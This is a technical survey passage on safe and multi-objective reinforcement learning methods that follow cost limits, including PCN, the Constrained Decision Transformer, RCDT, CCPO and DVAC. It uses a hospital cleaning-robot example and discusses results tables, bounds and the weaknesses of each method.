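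The safety experiments used eight tasks in which simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots earn reward for speed and incur costs in risky areas. Each task had six limits, and the demonstrations for each limit came from the highest-earning recorded episodes within it. The better of PDOA's two versions generates actions with a diffusion model. It met the limits or broke them only slightly or rarely, even when they were very tight, and performed nearly as well as a competing method that received the true limit as a number. The other version performed poorly because it relies on predicting the return for each preference, and the recordings contained many poor episodes. Two simpler ways of using the demonstrations broke the limits on most tasks.

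Lin and colleagues also built four tasks with two rewards and a limit on speed, and the better version again had a few violations left. In further tests it remained fairly safe with only 16 demonstrated steps, and a larger margin reduced the violations until the policies met the limits. These results concern average costs, estimated from five episodes per policy, and so reveal little about rare accidents. Someone also has to see the violations to choose a larger margin, so in a real deployment some would already have happened.

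A proof could replace part of this testing. Wu et al. (2021), in *Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration*, had already used deliberately pessimistic estimates to prove an upper bound on the constraint violation of a policy learned from an arbitrary dataset. The bound limits the violation but does not guarantee that it is zero. PDOA's margin is also conservative, but it applies to the preference weights, and its effect on the cost depends on the task.

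When the hospital changes its limit, PDOA needs new demonstrations and a new search for the weights, but the policy network does not need retraining. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the search adds delay, which makes the method unsuitable for systems that have to respond quickly. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that takes the limit as an input, so it needs no search. The method learns several policies from recorded data, each with a different balance of reward and cost. In each state, it follows the policy with the highest estimated future reward among those whose estimated cost fits the current limit. It consistently outperformed existing methods on 38 tasks. But because it chooses state by state, it would choose the worse combination in the example with the busy and quiet wards.

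## From 2022: networks that are asked for a return and a cost

A hospital with a limit of 5 close passes would probably find it easier to state the result it wants, such as 4 rooms and 5 close passes, than to look for weights or demonstrations that lead to it. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (PCN), Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) train a network that takes such a request as input. PCN treats the problem as classification. Given a state and a desired result, the network learns to pick the action that led to that result in the past.

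### Labelling episodes with their results

The network takes as input the state, the return vector that the agent should still collect, and the horizon, which is the number of steps the agent should take to collect it. It outputs a confidence score for each action.

The training examples come from the agent's own episodes, the first few of which consist of random actions. After an episode of $T$ steps, PCN labels every step $t$ with what followed it. Leaving out discounting, the labels are

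$$h_t = T - t, \qquad R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i.$$

Suppose the robot cleans 1 room with 3 close passes in the first half of a shift, and 3 rooms with 2 close passes in the second half. The label is 4 rooms and 5 close passes at the start of the shift, and 3 rooms and 2 close passes at the start of the second half. The network learns to predict the recorded action $a_t$ from the state and the labels by minimising $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, R_t)$, the standard classification loss.

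Q-learning can be unstable to train because its targets move whenever its estimates change, whereas the labels of a finished episode stay fixed. Even a bad episode is a usable example, because it shows how to get that result.

To find better policies, PCN sets targets slightly above what the agent has already achieved. It picks a random undominated return from the data and raises its value for one objective by a random amount, up to that objective's standard deviation among the undominated returns. If the data contain the results of A, B and C, the standard deviation for rooms is 3.4, so PCN might start from B and set a target of 6 rooms with 5 close passes. Networks generalise a little beyond their examples, so some of these targets lead to better episodes. PCN labels each new episode with its actual result, whether or not it reached the target.

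After each step, PCN updates the requested return by subtracting the reward it just received, and it shortens the horizon by 1. Pareto Q-learning follows a chosen vector in much the same way, but it subtracts averages stored in its table, so only PCN needs someone to keep measuring rewards and costs after deployment.

PCN stores a fixed number of episodes and first deletes those whose returns are farthest from the nearest undominated return. Keeping only undominated episodes would be risky early on, because the agent would repeat the few policies it has already found. If an episode has close neighbours on every objective, PCN doubles its distance and adds a small penalty, so duplicates and crowded results are deleted sooner and the data stay spread over the front.

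After training, a person picks a return vector and its horizon, and the agent takes the action with the highest confidence at each step. PCN doesn't add the objectives together, so it can learn B as easily as A or C. The published network needs a finite list of actions, although Reymond and colleagues expect that predicting a number instead of a class would extend it to continuous actions.

### How much of the front PCN found

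Reymond and colleagues compare PCN with two methods that also do not assume a weighted sum of the objectives. Multi-Objective Natural Evolution Strategies (MONES) learns a probability distribution over policy parameters and draws policies from it. The Radial Algorithm (RA) trains a fixed number of policies, each with a different weighting of the objectives' gradients. Besides Deep Sea Treasure and Minecart, the tests include Crossroad, in which the agent receives an image-like view of an intersection and switches the traffic lights. The two objectives in Crossroad are the number of cars that get through and the time they wait.

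The distance in the table is the largest shortfall from any point on the true front to the nearest policy found, so lower is better. All numbers are averages over five runs.

| Environment | Measure | PCN | MONES | RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Hypervolume | 22,845 | 17,385 | 22,437 |
| | Distance | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Minecart | Hypervolume | 197.6 | 123.8 | 123.9 |
| | Distance | 0.27 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
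| Crossroad | Hypervolume | 539.5 | 429.1 | 466.0 |
| | Distance | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

On Deep Sea Treasure, RA found only the two extreme policies out of ten, yet its hypervolume is within 2% of PCN's. The gap is much clearer in the distance. Only PCN recovered the whole front, though probably not in every run, since its average distance is above zero. On Crossroad, PCN's policies dominated every policy the other two methods found except the one that never switches the lights, which all three found.

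A fourth environment, Walkroom, is a grid world with two to nine objectives. With up to four objectives, PCN generally had the better hypervolume and average shortfall, but MONES matched or beat it on the largest shortfall, probably because PCN missed a few points. With more than four, MONES did much worse than PCN. RA needed so many separate policies that Reymond and colleagues could not run it beyond five objectives.

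These scores rate the set of policies as a whole. They don't measure how far each policy's result was from the one requested, which matters most to a hospital that requests 5 close passes and expects that number.

### The lucky-outcome problem

Suppose the robot can clean a crowded ward immediately or wait. If it cleans immediately, it always covers 10 rooms but makes either no close passes or 10 close passes, with equal probability. Waiting leaves time for only 2 rooms, with no close passes. The hospital has recordings of both choices and requests 10 rooms with no close passes.

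Every recorded shift with that result was a gamble, so the network learns to gamble when asked for it. The robot then averages 5 close passes, and half of its shifts have 10. The network correctly predicts which action came before the requested result, as it was trained to do, but it doesn't learn how often the same action led to other results.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that such a network learns from unlimited data. Let $\beta$ be the policy that collected the data and $R$ the requested return. Then

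$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(R \mid s,a)}{P_\beta(R \mid s)}.$$

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same rule with probability densities, for returns that can take any value. If the recordings contain equal numbers of gambles and waits, the probability of gambling under the hospital's request is $0.5 \times 0.5 / 0.25 = 1$. More recordings would not change this probability. The table below applies the rule to other requests.

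| Request | Matching recordings | Action | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rooms, 0 passes | half of the gambles | gamble | 5 |
| 10 rooms, 10 passes | the other half | gamble | 5 |
| 2 rooms, 0 passes | all the waits | wait | 0 |
| 10 rooms, 5 passes | none | undetermined | unknown |

The last request is the only one that describes the gamble correctly, and it has no examples.

PCN's way of deleting episodes makes the problem worse. Among single episodes, 10 rooms with no close passes dominates both other results. The unlucky gambles are farther from that result than the waits are, so PCN deletes them first. A hospital choosing from the remaining returns would see 10 rooms with no close passes as the best option, although no policy reliably achieves it.

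### When conditioning on a return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove when the learned policy achieves its request, for a single return with rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes from each starting state have exactly the requested return. Each action must have its usual reward and next state except with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the agent must subtract every reward from the request as it goes. For an episode of $H$ steps, the expected shortfall is then at most

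$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

In a deterministic environment $\varepsilon$ is 0, so the agent gets what the request specifies, even if the starting state is random. Otherwise the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. In the gamble, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.25, so the bound is 3, although the shortfall can be at most 1. For a 100-step episode and a request matched by 1% of recordings, the bound guarantees a shortfall of less than 1 only if $\varepsilon$ is below about one in a million.

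Sometimes a more modest request solves the problem. In one example, one action always returns 0.9, while another returns 1 in a tenth of cases and 0 otherwise. A request for 1 selects the second action, but a request for 0.9 selects the first. In another example, no request works. One action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the agent in the recorded data chose the better action in only a tenth of its episodes. Each action therefore accounts for half of the recorded successes, so when asked for success, the trained agent picks either action with equal probability. It succeeds 50% of the time, whereas always choosing the better action would succeed 90% of the time.

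Deterministic environments can also cause problems when data are limited. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a problem with $H$ steps per episode in which learning good behaviour requires roughly $10^{H/2}$ recorded episodes, or ten billion for 20 steps. This is because the method learns from the results of whole episodes, whereas Q-learning can combine the good beginning of one episode with the good ending of another. If the robot was careful on some mornings and some afternoons, but never for a whole shift, the recordings contain no example of what a request for a careful shift should produce.

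Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, identify the condition under which a network can reliably achieve a request: knowing that an episode will meet the request must not change the probabilities of what the environment does next. The hospital's request does not meet this condition, because knowing that the shift had no close passes raises the probability of a good outcome from 50% to 100%.

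Their remedy, ESPER, groups the recorded episodes before training the policy. One network assigns each episode to a group, and a second network uses the group label to help predict the environment's next state. The first network is trained so that the label doesn't improve that prediction but still carries information about the agent's actions. ESPER then averages the returns in each group and trains the policy on those averages. In the example, the gambles would ideally form one group, averaging 10 rooms and 5 close passes, and the waits another, averaging 2 rooms and no close passes. A request for no close passes would lead to waiting.

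Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer, a 2021 method that conditions on the return of single episodes, on three tasks with random outcomes. The highest possible average score on each task was 1. ESPER scored 1.00 on a small gambling problem, compared with −0.02 for the Decision Transformer. It scored 0.99 compared with 0.80 on Connect Four, and 0.81 compared with 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048. The tests had no separate safety cost. Even a perfect grouping of episodes would correct only the average.

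### The Constrained Decision Transformer

The Decision Transformer uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the next action from the requested return and the recent states and actions. It learns from a fixed set of recordings. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds the remaining cost to the input. Given a requested return of 80 and a cost of 10, the network is supposed to earn 80 units of reward while incurring at most 10 units of cost.

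Ordinary training doesn't distinguish the two numbers in this way, because the network learns to match both. The request may also be impossible to meet. If the hospital asks for 10 rooms with 5 close passes and the recordings contain only the results of A, B and C, the network could follow A and match the number of rooms, or follow B and match the number of close passes.

The Constrained Decision Transformer, or CDT, resolves such conflicts in favour of the cost by adding relabelled episodes to the data. It draws a cost at random from the recorded range, then draws a return higher than any recorded at that cost. Among the episodes with no more than that cost, it copies the one with the highest return and raises the copy's labels to match the impossible request. For a request of 10 rooms and 5 close passes, it copies episode B and adds 6 rooms to the return labels. The network learns to respond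 to an impossible request with the best recorded behaviour that stays within the requested cost.

CDT also predicts a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, and the training loss rewards some spread in that distribution. Liu and colleagues argue that a deterministic policy is more likely to drift into situations that the recordings don't cover, where its errors build up and can lead to violations.

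Relabelling can spread lucky outcomes. In the ward with the gamble, the best recorded shift without close passes is a lucky gamble, so CDT would copy it as the right response to even more ambitious requests. Liu and colleagues filter out isolated lucky episodes and copy from several episodes near the best one rather than only the best one. But these measures address rare luck, and half of the gambles in the example are lucky. Their analysis of datasets assumes that some policy can reliably reproduce every recorded episode, so it doesn't cover the gamble.

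### How closely CDT followed the requested cost

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five tasks in which simulated robots earn reward for running fast or moving in a circle, and incur costs for speeding or leaving a safe area. The table gives the average cost as a percentage of the limit, which was 10 per episode. Each number covers 20 episodes from each of three training runs.

| Task | CDT | CDT without relabelling | Decision Transformer with a cost input | Imitation of safe episodes only |
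|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 83% | 153% | 132% | 64% |
| Car-Circle | 85% | 138% | 214% | 74% |
| Car-Run | 45% | 189% | 1,183% | 1% |
| Drone-Circle | 88% | 135% | 238% | 56% |
| Drone-Run | 58% | 153% | 443% | 0% |

CDT kept its average cost within the limit on all five tasks. Without relabelling, it exceeded the limit on all five. So did a Decision Transformer with only a cost input added, and its cost on Car-Run was almost twelve times the limit. Imitating only the safe episodes was also safe but earned less reward, with a normalised average of 71 compared with CDT's 83.

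Liu and colleagues also varied the requested cost while keeping the requested return fixed, and included costs higher than any in the recordings. They compared CDT with multi-task behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions and takes the whole episode's cost as an extra input. Within the recorded range, CDT's cost followed the requested cost and stayed below it, and the cloning method also adapted to some extent. Above that range, CDT's cost levelled off, while the cloning method's cost rose sharply on Car-Run and its reward dropped on the other tasks.

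This is good evidence that one network can handle several limits. However, the limits requested outside the recorded range were looser, so CDT could meet them without changing its behaviour. A hospital is more likely to worry about a limit stricter than anything in its recordings, and CDT would break that limit if its cost levelled off in the same way.

Liu and colleagues also kept the requested cost fixed and raised the requested return. Without relabelling, the actual cost rose past the limit, but with relabelling it stayed within the limit even when the requested return was very high. A hospital that asks for too many rooms should therefore get fewer rooms than it asked for, rather than more close passes than it allowed.

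The recordings strongly affect safety. On two tasks, Liu and colleagues removed the episodes that earned high rewards by exceeding the cost limit, then trained three standard methods that ignore costs. The average cost fell from 358% of the limit to 97% for the Decision Transformer. For the other two methods, it fell from 420% to 85% and from 108% to 28%. A method can therefore look safe simply because its data contain little high-reward unsafe behaviour to imitate.

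Liu and colleagues say CDT's limitations include the lack of a safety guarantee and the need for immediate feedback on reward and cost during deployment. CDT needs this feedback because, like PCN, it subtracts each cost from the request. If the robot has 5 close passes left and makes 7, the remaining request becomes −2. Recorded costs are never negative, so the network has no examples of how to act on a negative request, even though the robot most needs to be careful once it has exceeded its limit.

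### RCDT and its adaptive cost penalty

In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first extend the theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to requests for both a return and a cost. Now $\alpha$ is the share of episodes that match both numbers, so it can be very small for a request with a high return and a low cost. Bai and colleagues conclude that such requests are unreliable when the recordings contain few matching episodes.

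They describe the theorem as a bound on the mismatch between request and result, but their inequality for cost limits only the requested cost minus the achieved cost. In the gamble, the request is 0 and the result is 5, so the difference is −5 and the inequality holds however small the bound is. Applying their inequality for returns to the number of close passes avoided should limit how far the achieved cost can exceed the requested cost, but that bound would still be too loose to exclude the gamble.

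Their method, RCDT, adds three terms to CDT's training. For each recorded episode $\tau$ with return $R(\tau)$ and cost $C(\tau)$, it minimises

$$-\,W_\tau \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \cdot) \;-\; \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[C(s,a)\big],$$

$$W_\tau = e^{k_R R(\tau)}\; \sigma\big(k_C\,(c_{\lim} - C(\tau))\big).$$

The dot stands for CDT's usual input, and the positive constants $k_R$ and $k_C$ set how strongly return and cost affect the weight $W_\tau$. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the weight favours episodes with high returns and with costs below the reference level $c_{\lim}$. Two other networks estimate the future reward $Q(s,a)$ and the future cost $C(s,a)$ of the policy's own actions.

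The penalty $\lambda$ follows the usual multiplier rule, except that a second reference level replaces the limit. Bai and colleagues set this level to 10 in all experiments and treat it as a training setting. A person still chooses the limit for deployment through the input.

The weights favour a lucky gamble over an unlucky one with the same return, so they strengthen the original error. The cost network learns from all recorded steps without these weights, so it would learn the gamble's average cost of 5. A large enough penalty could then discourage the gamble even when the request is for 10 rooms and no close passes. But the same $\lambda$ applies to every request, so a penalty strong enough for a strict limit may make the robot too cautious under a loose one.

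### How closely RCDT followed the requested cost

Bai and colleagues trained one RCDT network for each of 34 tasks and tested it at three cost limits without retraining. They also trained CDT again with its published settings. CDT's average cost exceeded the limit on 11 tasks, and RCDT's exceeded it on 5 of those 11. The table shows the average cost as a percentage of the limit on these 11 tasks.

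| Task | CDT | RCDT |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 201% | 178% |
| PointPush1 | 111% | 95% |
| PointPush2 | 169% | 99% |
| CarCircle1 | 178% | 214% |
| CarCircle2 | 345% | 246% |
| CarGoal1 | 101% | 99% |
| CarGoal2 | 161% | 162% |
| CarPush2 | 222% | 98% |
| AntCircle | 154% | 119% |
| Driving, medium difficulty, sparse traffic | 127% | 98% |
| Driving, medium difficulty, dense traffic | 251% | 52% |

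CDT again stayed within the limits on all five tasks from its original paper, which are among the 34. It failed only on other tasks, mainly ones where simulated vehicles have to reach goals, push objects or drive in circles near hazards. The original results were therefore repeatable, but they made the method seem to carry over to new tasks better than it does.

On the remaining 23 tasks, both methods stayed within the cost limits on average, often by a wide margin. RCDT's cost ranged from 0% of the limit for a running drone to 99% for a circling robot. On five tasks with a speed limit, its cost never exceeded 46% of the cost limit. RCDT also earned more reward on average than CDT in all three groups of tasks. The largest gain was in simulated driving, where RCDT's normalised return was 0.69 and CDT's was 0.40.

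TraC, which Bai and colleagues trained separately for each limit, exceeded the limits on four tasks, one fewer than RCDT, but earned less reward on average in every group. Training a single network for all limits therefore did not make RCDT much less safe than TraC.

The averages don't show whether a policy stayed within each limit. In the group that includes the goal and pushing tasks, the limits were 20, 40 and 80. A policy with a cost of 30 whatever was requested would reach 150%, 75% and 37.5% of them, an average of 87.5%, and so count as safe. Nine of the 29 tasks on which RCDT passed have averages between 95% and 99%, so it could easily have exceeded the strictest limit on some of them. CDT's original test, which varied the requested cost and plotted the result, gives better evidence that a network responds to the requested cost, but it covers far fewer tasks.

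Bai and colleagues also tested RCDT with parts removed on three tasks with speed limits. Without the cost penalty, the average cost rose from 46% to 82% of the limit for a swimming robot and from 45% to 54% for a hopping one. The penalty reduces costs, but plain CDT already stayed at or below 30% of the limit on all three tasks, so this experiment can't show whether the penalty prevents violations on tasks where CDT exceeds the limit.

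Harder tests left out the best 20% to 40% of the recorded episodes, or kept only the best and worst ones. RCDT stayed within the limits on average in all the tests, while CDT exceeded them twice, reaching 164% of the limit for a simulated cheetah and 150% for the hopping robot. These tests also used only tasks with speed limits, and included none of the five tasks on which RCDT had failed.

PCN, CDT and RCDT learn how to respond to a requested cost from the costs of single episodes, so their training labels partly reflect luck. Other methods train the policy on the cost limit itself and compare that limit with an estimate of future cost.

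## From 2023: policies that take the cost limit as input

If a policy takes the limit itself as input, a hospital that allows 5 close passes per shift can enter the number 5. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) train a policy $\pi(a \mid s, d)$ that receives the limit $d$ along with the state. Gathering experience at every possible limit would take too long, so they train on only a few limits and rely on the policy to generalise to others. Their method, CCPO, first learns to estimate return and cost for any limit, then uses these estimates to train the policy.

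### Estimating values for new limits

CCPO starts with several ordinary policies, one for each training limit, which collect the experience. From this experience it learns two Q-functions, one for the future return ($f=r$) and one for the future cost ($f=c$), in the form

$$Q_f(s,a \mid d) = \psi_f(s,a)^\top z_f(d).$$

The vector $\psi_f$ depends only on the state and action, and $z_f$ depends only on the limit. The network therefore needs only a new $z_f$ to estimate values at a new limit.

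For their theory, Yao and colleagues assume that each entry of $z_f(d)$ is a polynomial in $d$ plus a random error. This is reasonable if values change smoothly with the limit, but they can also jump. Suppose the hospital allows only deterministic policies and trains at limits of 0, 5 and 10, where the best returns are 2, 4 and 10 rooms. The quadratic through these points predicts 5.9 rooms at a limit of 7, but the best policy there is still B, with a return of 4. If the hospital also allows mixtures, the best return rises in a straight line between 0 and 10, and a polynomial fits it exactly.

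### Updating the policy for many limits

For each limit, CCPO calculates improved action probabilities $q$ from the current policy:

$$q(a \mid s,d) \propto \pi(a \mid s,d)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a \mid d) - \lambda_d\, Q_c(s,a \mid d)}{\eta_d}\right).$$

Here $\lambda_d$ is the weight on cost, and a larger $\eta_d$ keeps $q$ closer to the current policy. CCPO finds both numbers by solving a small convex problem, so that the estimated average cost is at most $d$ and the policy doesn't change too much at once. It then trains the policy network to imitate $q$ at many limits, including limits at which no agent has collected experience.

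For example, treat A (10 rooms, 10 close passes), B (4 rooms, 5 close passes) and C (2 rooms, no close passes) as three actions that the robot chooses between at the start of a shift. If the current policy picks each with equal probability and $\eta_d$ is fixed at 1, one update gives these results:

| Limit | Price $\lambda_d$ | A | B | C | Average rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 27% | 6% | 67% | 4.3 |
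| 5 | 0.80 | 47% | 6% | 47% | 5.9 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 67% | 6% | 27% | 7.5 |

The average cost equals the limit in each row. The returns are slightly below those of the best mixtures (4.4, 6 and 7.6 rooms) because the robot still picks B occasionally.

### What the violation bound covers

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy's expected cost can exceed the limit. With confidence $1-\alpha$,

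$$V_c(\pi_d) \;\le\; d + z_{\alpha/2}\,\sigma K_c \sqrt{M}\;\frac{B(p)}{N^{\beta(p)}}.$$

$N$ is the number of training limits, $p$ the degree of the polynomial, $\sigma$ the size of its random error, $M$ the number of features in $\psi_c$ and $K_c$ a bound on their size. $B$ and $\beta$ are functions of $p$, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is a constant from the normal distribution, about 1.96 for 95% confidence. The term added to $d$ also bounds the error in the Q-values. If a policy meets the limit according to an estimate, its true cost can exceed the limit by at most the error in that estimate.

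The bound assumes the product form and the polynomial described above, as well as training limits that divide the target range evenly. It applies only to limits inside that range. More training limits tighten the bound, but it guarantees zero violation only if $\sigma$ is zero.

The bound isn't a guarantee for the trained network. Nobody can determine $\sigma$ from a neural network, so a hospital can't convert the bound into a number of close passes. The proof also concerns the values of the optimal policy, whereas training uses estimates for the current, imperfect policy. The experiments use three training limits, which are enough to determine a quadratic but not a polynomial of higher degree.

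### CCPO at trained and untrained limits

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on five tasks in which simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run between two boundaries or move in a circle. They trained it at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested it at limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. They define the violation as the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't.

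Two of the baselines, SAC-Lag and DDPG-Lag, are standard Lagrangian methods that receive the limit as part of the state. The other two, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, train a separate policy for each training limit and blend the two whose limits $d_1$ and $d_2$ are closest to the new one:

$$\pi_d = \frac{d_2-d}{d_2-d_1}\,\pi_{d_1} + \frac{d-d_1}{d_2-d_1}\,\pi_{d_2}.$$

The table gives the average violation, with the average reward in brackets.

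| Task | CCPO | SAC-Lag | DDPG-Lag | Blended PPO-Lag | Blended TRPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.6 (711) | 5.3 (774) | 2.8 (763) | 3.1 (638) | 4.5 (699) |
| Car-Circle | 1.6 (406) | 12.2 (332) | 14.5 (449) | 9.1 (440) | 7.8 (461) |
| Drone-Circle | 0.3 (631) | 13.2 (694) | 19.6 (735) | 0.5 (393) | 6.6 (381) |
| Drone-Run | 0.2 (459) | 8.7 (356) | 11.3 (245) | 9.5 (399) | 48.0 (462) |
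| Ant-Run | 3.1 (661) | 8.5 (616) | 23.7 (595) | 5.2 (636) | 0.2 (630) |

CCPO had the lowest violation on four tasks. On Ant-Run, blended TRPO-Lag was much safer than CCPO and earned only 5% less reward. Its safety result contradicts Yao and colleagues' statement that all baselines had high violations on the three harder tasks.

Most of CCPO's advantage seems to come from its value estimates. Removing their product form raised its violation on Drone-Circle from 0.3 to 8.7, while removing the conditioned policy update raised it to 2.4. Training more separate policies helped the blending method only a little. With six training limits instead of three, blended TRPO-Lag's average violation on four tasks, excluding Ant-Run, fell from 16.7 to 12.5, while CCPO's was 0.7 with three.

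Blending is a weak way to combine policies, though. At a limit of 70, the weights are −0.5 and 1.5, so they can't be probabilities and must apply to the actions. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an equal blend drives straight into it. A mixture policy avoids this by picking one of the two policies at random. With the same weights as probabilities, it meets any limit between theirs on average, as long as each policy meets its own. So a hospital with two tested policies doesn't need a conditioned network to interpolate between their limits, provided it accepts random choices. But a mixture's average cost can't be lower than that of the lower-cost policy.

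The test also provides little evidence about limits outside the trained range, because the published averages combine the four untrained limits outside it (10, 15, 65 and 70) with the six inside it. The averages don't quite fit the stated list of limits either. On Ball-Circle, the average violation is 0.83 at untrained limits and 0.59 overall. If ten of the thirteen limits were untrained, the overall average would be at least 0.64, so the published one probably leaves out some limits.

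### A policy that takes the multiplier as input

*Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published the same year by Lee, Heo and colleagues, uses the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ as the input instead of the cost limit. The method, DVAC, draws a random multiplier for each training episode and rewards the agent with $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$. This reward is a weighted sum, so the network resembles the earlier ones that take preference weights. DVAC's main addition is an automatic search for the multiplier that meets a given limit.

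The search works because the cost of the best policy never rises as the multiplier increases. Let $R_\lambda$ and $C_\lambda$ be the return and cost of the best policy for $\lambda$, and let $\lambda' > \lambda$. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own multiplier:

$$R_\lambda - \lambda C_\lambda \ge R_{\lambda'} - \lambda C_{\lambda'}, \qquad R_{\lambda'} - \lambda' C_{\lambda'} \ge R_\lambda - \lambda' C_\lambda.$$

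Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda'-\lambda)(C_\lambda - C_{\lambda'}) \ge 0$, so $C_{\lambda'}$ is no larger than $C_\lambda$. DVAC can therefore use binary search over the multipliers. It gets each candidate's cost from a learned Q-function, so the agent doesn't have to try each multiplier out.

The hospital's cost still drops from 10 to 0 at a multiplier of 0.8, so a search for a multiplier that gives 5 close passes can only converge on 0.8. DVAC rewards some randomness in the policy, which makes such drops more gradual, but the proof leaves out this reward. Lee and colleagues also prove that exact updates converge to the best policy for every multiplier at once, if the number of actions is finite. The theorem doesn't cover their robots, because they use neural networks and continuous motor commands.

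In a simulated task where a robot travels to goals and avoids hazards, one DVAC network had an average cost of 10.1 at its safest setting and an average reward of 28.0 at its boldest. On all four simulated tasks, the multiplier from the search kept the average cost below the limit and above 63% of it. On one of them, a button-pressing task, DVAC's trade-offs were worse than those of separately trained policies.

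Lee and colleagues then changed the number of hazards from 8 to 4 or 12. When the search used states saved from training, the average cost was 12.4 with 4 hazards and 36.6 with 12. When it used the states the robot was currently seeing, the costs were 17.2 and 33.2. Using current states narrowed the gap, but the cost with 12 hazards was still almost twice the cost with 4.

On a real wheeled robot, DVAC earned a similar reward to three other methods, but its average cost was 3.7, while theirs ranged from 17.6 to 27.6. In a crowded simulation with more pedestrians than in training, its cost was 68.4, barely below the best competitor's 69.8.

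### What the user still has to calibrate

With CCPO and DVAC, the user doesn't have to find the right weights by hand, but someone still has to choose a sensible limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that when four methods used a limit of 20 on every task, returns fell to nearly zero for all four on the pushing and button-pressing tasks, although three still did well at reaching goals. A limit that works in one ward may therefore stop a robot in another ward from doing almost all of its work.

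*SB-TRPO* (2025) makes the more basic objection that any limit above zero permits some violations, and that the amount needed for learning to progress varies greatly between tasks. People therefore tend to set the limit to whatever makes training work rather than to the risk they will accept. If an accident must never happen, the limit has to be zero.

CCPO's formulas limit the discounted cost, but its tests measure the undiscounted cost of an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a close pass at step 100 counts only 0.37 times as much as one at the start. A hospital that sets its limit in close passes per shift therefore has to convert it first, and the conversion depends on when close passes usually happen.

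### Limits outside the trained range

Strict limits are harder to meet than loose ones, even for methods designed to switch between them. Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS, their policy-switching method, and the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) at three pairs of limits. At limits of 5 and 10, CAPS kept its average cost within the limits on 18 tasks and CDT did so on 11. The counts rose to 31 and 19 at limits of 15 and 30, and to 33 and 22 at limits of 30 and 60.

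A method can stay under a loose limit without responding to the limit. On one button-pressing task, CDT's average cost was 956%, 360% and 193% of the three limits, from tightest to loosest. A policy with a constant cost of 70 per episode would give similar percentages: 1,050%, 350% and 175%. CAPS's average cost was 136%, 35% and 33% of the limits, roughly what a constant cost of 10 would give, and it earned almost no reward at any of them. In other tests, *GAS* (2026) found that CDT broke tight limits and became too cautious under loose ones.

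With several limits, the user may also ask for an unfamiliar combination. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, measure how far a combination is from those in training by the relative change in each limit. If the hospital trained with limits of 5 close passes and 40 units of energy, a request for 4 and 50 changes them by −20% and +25%, which gives a distance of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.20^2 + 0.25^2)} \approx 0.23.$$

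On a drone task with three cost limits, the baselines exceeded the limits by more as the distance grew, while CORMA kept all three costs within them. However, the distance doesn't distinguish stricter limits from looser ones, so a large distance doesn't always mean a harder request.

CORMA is a sequence model that sets its own target return. For each limit, a small network predicts which returns are realistic, and CORMA combines the predictions using learned weights. If the predictions are 10 rooms for one limit and 4 for another, with equal weights and equal uncertainty, the combined prediction centres on 7, which is too many for the stricter limit. The weights therefore have to favour the limit that is hardest to meet. On ten tasks with two or three limits each, CORMA's highest cost, averaged over test episodes, never exceeded its limit. CAPS exceeded it on three tasks, as did CCAC, a 2025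 method that learns from recordings and takes the limit as an input. A multi-limit version of CDT exceeded it on nine.

### Limits that no policy can meet

A conditioned network accepts any number as a limit, including one that no policy can meet. In the earlier example of two wards, the cautious options result in 0 close passes in the busy ward and 5 in the quiet one. Each ward occurs half of the time, so every policy averages at least 2.5 close passes. If the hospital enters a limit of 2, CCPO's update has no solution, but the trained network will still choose actions.

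Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, deal with this by first learning the lowest achievable expected cost, without regard to reward. Write $V_c^\star(s)$ for this cost from state $s$, and $Q_c^\star(s,a)$ for the lowest cost after taking action $a$. Their method, BCRL, gives the agent a budget $b$ and permits only actions with $Q_c^\star(s,a) \le b$. The budget starts at $b_0$ and becomes $b'$ after each step:

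$$b_0 = V_c^\star(s_0) + d - \mathbb{E}\big[V_c^\star(s_0)\big], \qquad b' = V_c^\star(s') + \frac{b - Q_c^\star(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

With a limit of 5, the robot can make $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$ close passes above the minimum. Its budget is therefore 2.5 in the busy ward and 7.5 in the quiet one. It can't take the option with 5 close passes in the busy ward, but it can take the option with 6 in the quiet ward. This gives the good combination of 12.5 rooms and 3 close passes, which the robot missed when it applied the limit of 5 in each ward separately.

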